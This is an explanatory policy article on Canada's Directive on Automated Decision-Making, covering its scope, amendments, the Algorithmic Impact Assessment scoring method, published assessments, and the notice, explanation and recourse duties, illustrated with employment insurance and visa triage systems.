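# Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making

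## What the directive is and which decisions it covers

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a binding rule that the Canadian federal government set for its own departments. It took effect on 1 April 2019 and governs their use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people and businesses, such as whether someone gets a benefit, a permit or a visa. It does not cover private companies or provincial governments. It also excludes much of the federal government's own AI, because its scope depends on the kind of decision rather than the technology. It can cover a short list of if-then rules, but not a language model that summarises news articles for civil servants.

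The directive applies a principle from administrative law to software. Canadian officials already owe people procedural fairness, the duty to decide by a fair process, and that duty is stricter when more is at stake for the person. Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards.

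### Legal authority

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. Staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (the Secretariat), the department that supports the committee, drafted the directive and oversee it.

Federal management rules are ranked. The highest is a statute, in this case the Financial Administration Act, whose section 7 empowers the Treasury Board to act on general administrative policy. Under the Act, the Board issues policies, which set objectives and make deputy heads, the senior public servants in charge of departments, accountable for them. Directives rank below policies. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, describe a directive as a mandatory instrument, usually aimed at managers and specialists, that explains how a deputy head's officials must meet a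 policy's objective. The three were members of the Secretariat's policy team writing for consultations in 2022, and they state that the views are the team's and not the government's. Guidelines rank lowest and are only advisory. For instance, the Guideline on Service and Digital recommends that departments choose the simplest model that will do the job.

A directive binds officials much as an employer's rules bind staff. It is not legislation, and the fact that it binds officials does not settle whether a member of the public can rely on it in court.

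The 2021 edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), rests on section 7 of the Act and on section 4.4.2.4 of the Policy on Service and Digital, which makes deputy heads accountable for the responsible and ethical use of automated decision systems. The 2019 text was probably issued under the information-technology rules instead of that policy, and the Secretariat probably moved it to the policy two years later, without changing the underlying statutory power. An early French draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés*, cited section 7 together with section 8.1.1 of the Directive on Management of Information Technology. The information-technology directive was still in force when the directive on automated decisions began in April 2019; the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's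 *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025) replaced it only from 1 April 2020. Bitar and colleagues also report that the first round of amendments, in 2021, updated the references to other policies.

### From white paper to launch

Work on the directive began with a white paper on AI in government, which the timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates from October 2016. According to the version history in the paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* (Government of Canada, 2018), the drafters released a first draft for public comment on 27 October 2017 and were still preparing a version for translation the following April. They proposed seven principles for all later Treasury Board policy on AI, the first being that people should always be governed by people. Earlier drafts also had a risk test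 in an appendix, which the drafters removed in November 2017 with the note that it belonged "more in directive format". The directive's impact assessment probably developed from this test.

The directive was drafted between October 2017 and March 2019. A workshop in January 2018 drew more than 100 participants from departments and agencies, a Justice taskforce advised on legal issues from June, and the Secretariat consulted the Privacy Commissioner in September and held sessions in Toronto and Montreal. The Secretariat names universities and AI organisations as the outside participants in those sessions. Public-service unions first appear on the timeline in 2022, which may help to explain why the original directive did not protect the government's own employees.

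The directive was delayed at least once. AJCACT, a Canadian research project on technology and justice, summarized a late 2018 draft in *Canada Treasury Board’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which gives 26 November 2018 as the date of effect. Jane Philpott, President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019. In its news release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat boasted that the process was unprecedented in government for its openness.

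### Dates, and the position of older systems

The directive was launched publicly on 4 March 2019 and took effect on 1 April 2019. Departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

The rules for systems already in use changed over time. The early French draft would have given departments three months to assess every system in production, and then required them to bring each one into compliance in due course. The law firm Osler found no exemption for existing systems in the final text, and warned suppliers to check products they had already sold (*Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, June 2019). But section 5.5 of the 2021 edition limits the directive to systems that a department developed or procured after 1 April 2020. If Osler read the original correctly, the Secretariat narrowed the directive in its first amendments, and a department that bought a system in January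 2020 would no longer have had to comply.

An old system can lose its exemption. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last revised in June 2025, it counts as new once a department significantly modifies it, for example by upgrading its analytical power, applying it to a different group of clients or using it for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and a move to cloud hosting don't end the exemption, nor does retraining a model if the system works much as before. Departments had published only five impact assessments by the time of the third review, and the first reason Bitar and colleagues gave for the low number was the exemption for older systems.

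### The scope tests

Under the original scheme, the directive covered a system only if it met six conditions in addition to the date rule. Two of these conditions, the limit to external clients and the word "recommend", later caused trouble. Both date from 2019. Osler quotes the "recommend" wording, and the external-client limit appears in McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, another law firm's summary from soon after the directive took effect.

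The directive covers only administrative decisions, which an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative and which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include assessing a permit application, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Research, programme evaluation and policy drafting do not qualify. This condition alone excludes much of what departments do with AI. Bitar and colleagues cite a count by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT provider, of more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20, including AI of every kind at every stage of development.

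Until 2023, a system also had to serve an external client to be covered, meaning a person or business outside the federal government, such as someone applying for employment insurance or a passport. The client did not have to be a citizen. The stated objective in the 2021 edition was to reduce risks "to Canadians", but the scope clause referred to clients, which included asylum seekers, foreign students and people applying for visas from abroad.

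The directive covered any system, tool or statistical model "used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client", and it defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement. Osler noted that, read literally, this includes Excel models and mathematical formulas. In its scope guide, the Secretariat has since used judgement as the test, excluding software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a regulation that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over. Software that applies rules officials devised from their own experience and discretion is covered, however simple the code.

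The directive applies only to systems in production, so test environments are exempt. A pilot counts as production if its outputs feed into decisions about real clients.

The Policy on Service and Digital exempts national security systems from the directive entirely. The Secretariat now asks departments to meet every requirement that would not injure national security, but they are not obliged to.

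Finally, the directive must apply to the institution making the decision. It covers departments as the Financial Administration Act defines them, about 97 institutions by the Secretariat's count. The most notable exclusion is the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, because its founding statute exempts it. The agency sent people to the January 2018 workshop, and the white paper had used the agency's tax processing as its example of automated rules already in use. The Department of National Defence is covered, but the Canadian Armed Forces are not. The 2021 edition also excludes seven agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. They and the Crown corporations may sign agreements with the Secretariat to adopt the requirements.

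### A benefit claim, a hiring tool and a text reader

If a department bought software in 2021 to review employment insurance claims and recommend approval or denial to an officer, the directive would apply once the software was in use. The software would be recommending an administrative decision about an external client, which is covered even though the officer makes the final decision. Software that only calculated the weekly payment from a published formula would be exempt under the later guide.

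Until 2023, the directive did not cover tools that screen applicants for public-service jobs. Hiring someone affects legal interests, and Bitar and colleagues accept that such choices can count as administrative decisions. But the government classes recruitment as an internal service, so these tools failed the directive's external-client test, seemingly even when the candidate came from outside government. Such tools had been used in a campaign to diversify the executive ranks, where they shortlisted candidates based on behavioural assessments and matched them to vacancies.

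It is harder to tell whether the directive covers software that only reads the text on a scanned application and copies it into a database. Bitar and colleagues say it does, as it does scoring for eligibility, because the intent was to cover any system that could influence the decision. Their position is sensible in that a misread income figure can lead to a refused claim just as a bad score can. But it requires a very broad reading of "recommend", and a department could reasonably conclude that such a tool recommends nothing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guide offers support for both views. It counts a system that provides information to an officer as partial automation, which is covered, but excludes clerical tasks such as checking that a form has no empty mandatory fields. Pure transcription looks closer to clerical work, but the directive clearly applies once the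 software selects or summarises the facts that an officer sees.

### How the scope changed in 2023 and 2025

Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had raised concerns about the directive's scope, and news of automated hiring heightened those concerns. Bitar and colleagues agreed that the scope was too narrow. They pointed to New York City, which had passed a law in 2021 requiring employers to audit hiring tools for bias, and argued that excluding internal services could damage public trust in the government's own use of AI. They also found the word "recommend" in section 5.2 misleading. It seemed to set a high threshold, and departments inferred that the directive didn't cover systems that played a smaller part in a decision. The team proposed replacing "recommend" with "support".

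The Treasury Board's amendments took effect on 25 April 2023. Chief Information Officer Catherine Luelo told deputy heads in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that the directive now covered internal services such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Internal services that involve no administrative decision, such as one department running another's email, would still fall outside it. The amended text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, no longer contains the word "recommend" or the clause limiting it to external services. It applies to systems used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client".

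The Secretariat thus chose wording closer to its late 2018 draft instead of "support". That draft, as AJCACT summarised it, covered technology designed to produce "measurements or assessments" of an individual's case. The new phrase clearly covers a risk score or ranking that an officer then weighs, but it applies less clearly to the text reader, which makes no assessment.

New systems had until 25 October 2023 to meet the amended requirements. Existing ones had until 25 April 2024 to adopt the new measures.

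The June 2025 amendments followed a fourth review and appear to have changed the directive's scope only modestly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the 2023 scope of decisions and related assessments. It merged the two scope clauses into one and added an exclusion for systems used solely for research and experimentation. In its scope guide of 24 June 2025, the Secretariat includes the same exclusion and explains that it did not want to burden researchers or discourage exploration. The practical effect is small because the directive already exempted test environments. The guide's passage on excluded institutions does not mention the agents of Parliament, whom the 2021 and 2023 texts exclude by name, so it is unclear whether their status has changed.

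### Who answers for a system

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system, rather than the head of the IT branch, is responsible for compliance unless the deputy head names someone else. The deputy head remains accountable under the Policy on Service and Digital. The Chief Information Officer of Canada issues guidance and maintains the impact assessment. Under the 2021 edition, the Chief Information Officer could also grant exceptions after consulting the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a government committee on technology. Suppliers have no duties under the directive, but it affects their contracts because a department cannot comply unless its supplier hands over the software and allows tests.

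On paper, a department that breaks the rules faces any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. Under a separate Framework for the Management of Compliance, mild cases call for training or persuasion, while in severe cases an individual can face a financial penalty and an institution can lose some of its authority to act.

Bitar and colleagues state that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the directive by the third review. That is weak evidence of good compliance, because they thought many institutions might not know that the directive existed or which systems it covered. The sanctions also come from within the executive. The Treasury Board and its Secretariat wrote the directive, advise departments on how to follow it, and decide whether to punish a breach.

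### The review clause

The drafters expected the technology to change quickly, so they required a review of the directive every six months. The Secretariat could not keep to this schedule. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and three more reviews fell due in that time. When the amended text came out in spring 2021, the government's use of AI had already changed significantly. The second review produced guidelines instead of amendments. By April 2023, the Secretariat had finished three of the eight required reviews.

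Bitar and colleagues, whose team carried out the reviews, gave several reasons against reviewing the directive every six months. Amending a directive requires wide consultation and high-level approval. Departments were adopting automated decision systems slowly, so there was seldom enough new experience to learn from after six months. Frequent changes also made the rules unpredictable for departments and the people they serve. The team was permanently in what Bitar and colleagues call "review mode", sometimes with two reviews open at once, which left less time to tell departments about the directive and help them apply it.

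The 2023 amendments replaced the clause with a review every two years, plus extra reviews when the Chief Information Officer requests them. The new interval has proved more realistic. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives a timetable for the fourth review, with consultation closing on 8 January 2025 and publication due in late spring. The resulting amendments came in June, 26 months after the previous set.

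## How a system's impact level is set

A department whose system falls under the directive must next assess how much is at stake in the system's decisions. It uses the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns points for risk and converts the total into an impact level.

### The four levels

The directive describes each level by the size of the likely impact and by how reversible and lasting the effects tend to be. It considers impacts on people's rights, their health or well-being, their economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems. The wording below comes from the 2021 edition, and the score bands come from the Secretariat's current guide.

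| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Share of maximum risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | 76% to 100% |

A system's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets its impact level, so a department cannot choose the level by picking whichever of these descriptions fits. In the 2021 edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tied the safeguards to the level "as determined by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment".

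### Completing the questionnaire

Departments assess their own systems by filling in a form. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (last revised on 28 May 2026), a team from several disciplines should complete it with help from the department's lawyers, privacy office and diversity specialists.

The team completes the form at the start of the design phase, to learn which safeguards to plan for, and again just before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version. After launch, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

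The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps taken to manage the risk.

| Part of the form | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
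| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on people and ecosystems, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the team consulted and what it did with their concerns | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
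| **Mitigation total** | | **41** | **77** |

Under the guide, a team that does not know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where an unknown risk counts as a small one. The first assessment is therefore likely to understate the system's impact, because that is when the team knows least about the system.

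### From answers to a level

The answers in the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score, and the remaining answers add up to the mitigation score. The tool then works out a "current score" as follows:

- If the mitigation score is less than 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score.

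The current score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level. In the current version, a department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction, and there is no partial deduction for a lower score.

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only when the raw score is a little above a boundary. For example, a system with a raw score of 90 out of 169 (53%) is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its current score falls to 76.5 (45%), which is Level II. A system with a raw score of 110 would stay at Level III however good its safeguards were. If a department later adopts the safeguards required at a system's level, that does not lower the level by itself. The department has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

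### A worked example from employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs employment insurance, recalculates a claim when new information arrives. The department had generated about 300,000 of these recalculation tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers.

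In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model has a raw impact score of 30. Questions about data account for 18 points, including 4 for using personal information, 4 for combining several sources and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. The impact questions add 9, mostly single points for answers such as "little to no impact". Another 2 points are for likely delays without the system, and 1 is for the type of decision.

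The maximum scores at that time were apparently 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, as in the May 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The raw score of 30 was therefore 23.8% of the maximum. The mitigation score of 29 was 63% of the maximum, too low for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30 and the model was at Level I.

The department answered "no" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A "yes" had been worth 3 points in the previous version of the form. If it was still worth 3, a "yes" would have raised the score to 33, or 26.2%, and moved the system from Level I to Level II. (A score of 32 would be 25.4%, which falls in the gap between the published bands.) The department could then have returned the system to Level I by earning eight more mitigation points,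 since the deduction would have cut the score to about 28.

Employment and Social Development Canada had answered "yes" to the question on public scrutiny in an earlier document with the same title, which assessed a nearly identical model for a one-time reduction of the backlog. That model scored only 27 points but was at Level II, which starts above a quarter of the maximum score, so the maximum must have been below 108 then. The Secretariat later added questions, which raised the maximum, and the new model scored few points on most of them. Without both the higher maximum and the changed answer on scrutiny, the new model would not have dropped to Level I, where almost none of the graded safeguards apply. The form does not require an explanation for the answer on scrutiny, so a reader cannot tell why it changed.

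Some systems are further from a boundary. IRCC (2023), the immigration department, reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for one system. Using the same maximums, that is 41% for risk and 76% for mitigation. Two more mitigation points would have earned the deduction, but this would only have lowered the system's score to 35%, which is still Level II.

### Why the designers chose a score, and how they revised it

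Kaye interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two of the officials who oversee the tool, for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. The main reason Hall gave for scoring was that it ties the strictness of the requirements to the system's risk. The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how important that question is compared with the others. Using personal data, for example, raises the score.

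The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version from when the directive was still a proposal, had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes. It displayed a final level and separate percentages for impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. The later tool instead combines all the risk points in one total and counts mitigation separately. It had 85 questions in May 2024 and now has 106.

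Some additions responded to known gaps. Bitar and colleagues had noted that departments did not have to justify automating a decision, and the form now includes questions about this. The Secretariat also added questions on personal and de-identified information. In 2023 it added Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for examining how a measure affects groups that differ by gender, age, disability or ethnicity.

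### Weaknesses of the method

The most obvious weakness is that the people who want to launch a system also score it. Deshaies told Kaye that assessments had improved but still varied in quality, and that departments did not have to work with the Secretariat's team on them. IT staff had often done the early ones, and Deshaies doubted that technical experts without a background in law or human rights were equipped to do them.

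The employment insurance assessment shows that a published form may have had little checking. Employment and Social Development Canada used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effects on people's rights and dignity would be small. It gave the system 4 risk points because the model connects to other IT systems, and then claimed a mitigation point because the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, though both answers can hardly be right. The directive requires review by outside experts only for systems at Level II or above, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake.

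The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the impact level and scores on the page, and users may run it as often as they like, so answers are easy to adjust. A team can use this to find a safer design, which is presumably the intention, or to find answers that give a more convenient impact level.

Adding unlike harms together is a deeper problem, which better answers would not solve. The directive defines the levels by impact, but the impact section provides only 52 of the 169 risk points. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points (36%) and be at Level II, even if its effects were very severe and permanent. Adding every point available for data would bring it to 115 (68%), which is still Level III. The first case is extreme, because real systems nearly always score something in the other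 areas, but the scoring rule has no override for a single grave harm.

Giving data and design so much weight is defensible because they affect how likely a system is to go wrong, while the impact questions measure how bad that would be. But risk estimates normally multiply likelihood by severity, and this tool adds them. A harmless system with complicated data can therefore score as high as a dangerous one with simple data.

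Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar at Concordia University who took part in consultations on the tool, described two criticisms of the questionnaire in an interview for *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021). The first is that the format may limit how well the tool can evaluate a system, and the second is that the score leaves room for interpretation. Many mitigation questions cover only whether a procedure exists. For example, the employment insurance team earned 2 points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, although the process was not public and the form does not show what the tests found.

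The assessments are still valuable to people outside government. Kaye describes them as the main public source on the automated systems that affect the clients of William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer. Tao was most surprised by the Gender-based Analysis Plus report that the immigration department published with its assessment of a work-permit tool. The report helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants.

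### A classroom test of three assessment forms

In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari's *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* compared the Canadian form with one from the US Chief Information Officers Council and one from Microsoft. The researchers recruited 38 students from a university course on AI ethics and put them in teams of three or four. Each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team had one 80-minute online session to assess one of two imaginary products, either a realistic video chatbot for general use or one for screening job candidates. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

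Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. They also assigned more responsibility to machine-learning experts, and this increase was largest with the Canadian form, at 0.42 points. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the form's detailed mitigation section may explain the difference.

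Several students could not work out how the Canadian tool calculated its scores or what the scores meant, and one wanted to see which alternative answers would have produced a lower score. Another pointed out that the form gave credit for having an in-house procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found the form a poor fit because it requires a defined use. This matters less under the directive, which applies to systems used in particular administrative decisions.

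The study was small, and the students assessed imaginary products for a private firm, with a single paragraph of background. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone may explain some of the change. The best evidence that the forms had an effect is that students with the same form tended to raise the same new concerns. Five students using Microsoft's form, and nobody else, added stereotyping, which that form mentions. The contents of the Secretariat's questionnaire are therefore likely to influence which risks a department considers.

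### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to start publishing their assessments. In February 2021, ten months after the compliance deadline, Borthwick cited the *Globe and Mail* newspaper, which had counted only one published assessment, the Treasury Board's own. The Secretariat replied that departments were responsible for publishing their results and that more would appear as they became available.

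The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had not assessed two AI hiring services. A spokesperson said this was because AI had not made the final hiring decisions, but the directive also covered systems that only recommend a decision. The department probably had no duty to assess the hiring services anyway, because the directive did not yet apply to internal services.

The number had reached five by the third review in 2022. Bitar and colleagues attributed the low number to the exemption for older systems, low awareness of the directive, and the pandemic, which had forced many departments to move resources elsewhere. The pandemic only partly explains it, since it also created new systems to assess. One early assessment covered the software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, a digital platform for travellers.

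Bitar and colleagues expected the rate to rise, and it did. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in August 2024, nearly half of them for immigration systems. The Open Government Portal, where departments publish their results, has since added at least four: one from the border agency (13 November 2024), one for inspections of employers who hire foreign workers (6 June 2025), one on passport facial recognition (20 August 2025) and one on study permit extensions (12 November 2025). Unless departments have withdrawn some, there are now at least 26.

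The original directive did not say when an assessment had to be published. The 2021 edition required departments to complete it before launching a system and to release the final results, but set no deadline for the release. The Secretariat encouraged departments to publish before launch, but Bitar and colleagues report that some did not, so people could be subject to a system before they could read about its risks.

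The amendments of 25 April 2023 closed this gap, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now requires departments to complete the assessment and release its results "prior to the production of any automated decision system". The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication. The current guide lists approval as a step in updating an assessment. This makes a senior official answerable for the score, but the official still belongs to the department that wants to use the system.

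### Comparison with the federal AI Register

In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, a public list of AI systems in federal institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. They found few completed impact assessments in the register and took this as a sign of a gap between the directive's requirements and practice. With at least 26 published assessments against 409 systems, or about 6%, compliance looks very poor.

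The register and the list of published assessments cover different things. The register includes chatbots, translation software and legal research tools that play no part in an administrative decision. About 44% of its systems were still in development, and a department does not have to publish an assessment until just before launch. The register also includes an anomaly detector at the Canada Revenue Agency, which is outside the directive, and it can include systems old enough to be exempt.

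The directive also covers software with simple rules, which a department may not consider AI. A single assessment can cover several tools, as one for privately sponsored refugee applications does. The register also has gaps. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa and permit applications, under that name.

A tool used by government employees can still affect the public. For example, officers use the employment insurance model in the register to help decide whether to re-examine someone's benefit. Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems in the register, but that doesn't mean the directive exempts most of them as internal tools.

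Das and colleagues also cite a study that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12. This percentage also does not show how many of the tools needed an assessment. A fair measure of compliance would count only systems that are in use, inform an administrative decision and are new enough for the directive to cover. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's users, status and vendor, but not whether it contributes to such a decision.

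## What affected people must be told and how they can challenge a decision

The impact level determines how much a department must tell the people whose cases a system handles. The immigration department runs visitor visa applications from abroad through a triage system that it has assessed at Level II. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some of the routine ones eligible. An officer still screens those applicants for admissibility and makes the final decision on every file, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

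### Notice before the decision

Departments must give notice starting at Level II. They must state prominently, in plain language, that an automated system will make the decision "in whole or in part", and do so in every service channel they use, whether online, in person, by mail or by phone. The table shows the requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 edition.

| Level | Notice before the decision | Explanation after the decision |
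|---|---|---|
| I | None | A general explanation of common results, such as a page of frequently asked questions |
| II | A plain-language notice in every service channel | An explanation with each decision that denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action |
| III and IV | The same notice, plus published documentation of how the system works, how it supports the decision, the results of reviews or audits, and the training data | The same as at Level II |

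A sentence on the application website could be enough to meet the notice requirement for the woman in Lagos. The immigration department does not have to notify her personally or tell her whether the system sorted or approved her file. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026) reports that applicants who face refusals, long delays or requests for more documents often have no way of finding this out. But the department publishes more than a Level II notice must contain. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists its automated tools and briefly explains what each one does and how it works.

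The directive does not require departments to tell people about a Level I system. Employment and Social Development Canada's employment insurance model is at Level I, so the directive does not require the department to notify claimants that the model helps decide whether an officer re-examines their benefit. The nearly identical earlier model was at Level II, which does require a notice.

In administrative law, the duty to give notice normally includes giving people a chance to respond before an official decides. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Paul Daly argues that the directive's focus on notice understates this duty. If the woman in Lagos learns only that software will sort her application, she doesn't know what might count against her and can't respond to it.

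### Explanation after a refusal

The department must give the applicant a "meaningful explanation" of how and why it reached the decision if the officer refuses the visa, but not if the officer approves it. Daly objects that biased approvals therefore escape scrutiny. This matters for a system that automates only favourable findings. If it favoured applicants from certain countries, the department would not have to explain the biased approvals.

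The original directive did not define "meaningful", so a department could have defended either a short explanation or a fuller one. A short refusal letter might have told the applicant only that her savings were too small for the trip and that the officer doubted she would leave Canada. That explains why the officer refused her, but arguably not how the decision was made, since it omits the triage system. A fuller letter would have described the software's part in the process, the data it used and how it classed her application.

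In the third review, Bitar and colleagues warned that clients could be treated unequally because some departments would interpret the phrase more generously than others. Departments might also need the Secretariat's advice case by case, and vague rules exposed the government to legal risk. The team added that a model can be explainable without being understandable to a client. For example, a technical method may approximate how a neural network produced a score without giving the client an explanation she can follow.

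Bitar and colleagues contrasted the directive with France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which created a legal right to an explanation of automated administrative decisions. A 2017 decree specifies what the explanation must cover:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data and their source
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the person
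- the operations that the system carried out

The directive already required some of this information at Levels III and IV, but only as a general notice about the system. The team proposed four similar criteria for explanations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat adopted them in the amended text of April 2023 and added two more: a justification of the decision and, where appropriate, the client's options for recourse. The invented examples below show what a Level II visa refusal would now have to include.

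| Required content | Example for the applicant in Lagos |
|---|---|
| The system's role | Software sorted your application by complexity. An officer decided it. |
| Training and client data, with their source and method of collection | The software used the answers on your form. We developed it from past visa applications. |
| Criteria and operations | It checked your travel history and family details against a set of rules. |
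| Output and how to interpret it | It sent your file for a full review. This was not a finding against you. |
| Justification and principal factors | The officer found that your savings would not cover a three-month stay. |
| Recourse | You may ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge this decision. |

The Canadian criteria are still less demanding than the French ones in one respect, because they require the department to explain the principal factors behind a decision but not how the parameters were weighted. The applicant would learn that her savings mattered but not how much. The department must also publish a general description of the same elements through its impact assessment and ensure people can find it on its website. At Level I, only this general description is required.

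The triage system's safeguards make these explanations harder to write. According to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues analysed, officers do not know the triage rules or see the system's analysis, so that the software does not influence them. An officer who refuses a visa therefore cannot describe how the software classed the application, and someone else in the department would have to add that to the letter.

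### What visa applicants could learn in practice

Das and colleagues compared the official documents on the triage system with what applicants wrote online. The documents were the impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5%) in the three topics specific to visitor visas.

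The official documents contain a fair amount about the system's design. Its model is a decision tree, a set of branching rules that is easier to follow than most machine-learning models. The National Research Council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. But the assessment gives little detail about which facts the system uses, how it defines its complexity tiers or how the sorting affects processing. It mentions records of bias testing and other safeguards, many of which the department has not published.

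Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's experience. One person posted that a friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets for the purpose of the trip, and the poster asked whether that sum was really not enough. Other users advised applicants to prove they owned property or to include a letter from an employer approving their leave.

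The passage quoted from the refusal letter gives a principal factor but does not describe any software. This does not prove a breach, because the poster may have left out part of the letter, or the department may have sent it before the 2023 criteria applied.

Many of the posts were about waiting. Users compared their own waits with official processing times, which one user said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to arrive before her due date in November and did not know whether to reapply at once or wait. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment neglects this kind of harm. The directive's explanation rules also neglect it, because triage affects how quickly the department handles an application, but the department has to give an explanation only after a refusal.

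The study also found that applicants suspected their nationality, or a visa from another country, affected how the department treated them. The posts can't show whether the applicants were right, but the published report on the department's work-permit tool revealed that country of origin affected how that tool sorted applicants.

Reddit users are not a representative sample, and people with a refusal or a long delay are probably more likely to post. The posters rarely mentioned algorithms, and much of their confusion would probably exist even if officers handled every step by hand. The study is better evidence that official documents fail to answer applicants' questions than that automation caused the problem. Departments have some reason to keep exact thresholds private, since applicants could tailor their answers to them. But Das and colleagues point out that guesswork may also encourage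 applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to check and adds delays.

### Recourse against a decision

The directive makes departments responsible for "providing clients with any applicable recourse options that are available to them" to challenge automated decisions. The word "available" implies that the options must already exist. The clause does not set up an appeal body, give any official the power to reverse a decision or set a deadline for a reply. Bitar and colleagues give a much stronger description, writing that the directive "establishes a recourse mechanism" and suggesting that it can reduce the need for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted fairly and reasonably.

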